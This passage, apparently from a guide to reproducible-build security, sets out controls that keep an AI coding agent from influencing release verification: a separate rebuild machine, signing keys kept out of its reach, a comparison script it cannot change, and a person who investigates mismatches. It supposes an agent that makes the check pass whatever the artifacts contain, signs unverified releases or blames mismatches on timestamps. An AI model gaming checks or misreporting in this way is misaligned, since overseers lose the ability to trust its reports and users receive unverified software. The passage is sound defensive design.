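The agent should have no account on the second build machine, which should fetch the approved source itself instead of accepting files from the agent. The machine should also share no cache with the original and take its compiler from an image that the agent cannot edit. The rebuild will still run the agent's build scripts, so the organisation should discard the machine afterwards and compare the artifacts somewhere else, where no build script runs.

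The agent must also have no access to the keys that sign releases or attestations. If it can sign a release, it can give a valid signature to an artifact that was never compared. It is safer to have a separate service that signs only after the artifacts match. In the TanStack attack, the attacker's code found a short-lived credential while the release job was running, so using short-lived credentials is not enough on its own.

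Finally, the agent must not control the comparison, or it could make the check pass whatever the artifacts contained. The curl project keeps its verification script in the repository and advises users to read it before trusting it. That suits a public project, but a company should run a copy of the script that its agent cannot change, and protect the list of permitted mismatches in the same way.

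Someone also has to decide what a mismatch means. Most mismatches have harmless causes, so an agent could plausibly blame any of them on a timestamp. Debian's rule is a good model. If a build stops being reproducible after an edit, the release should wait until a person has found the cause without relying on the agent's explanation.
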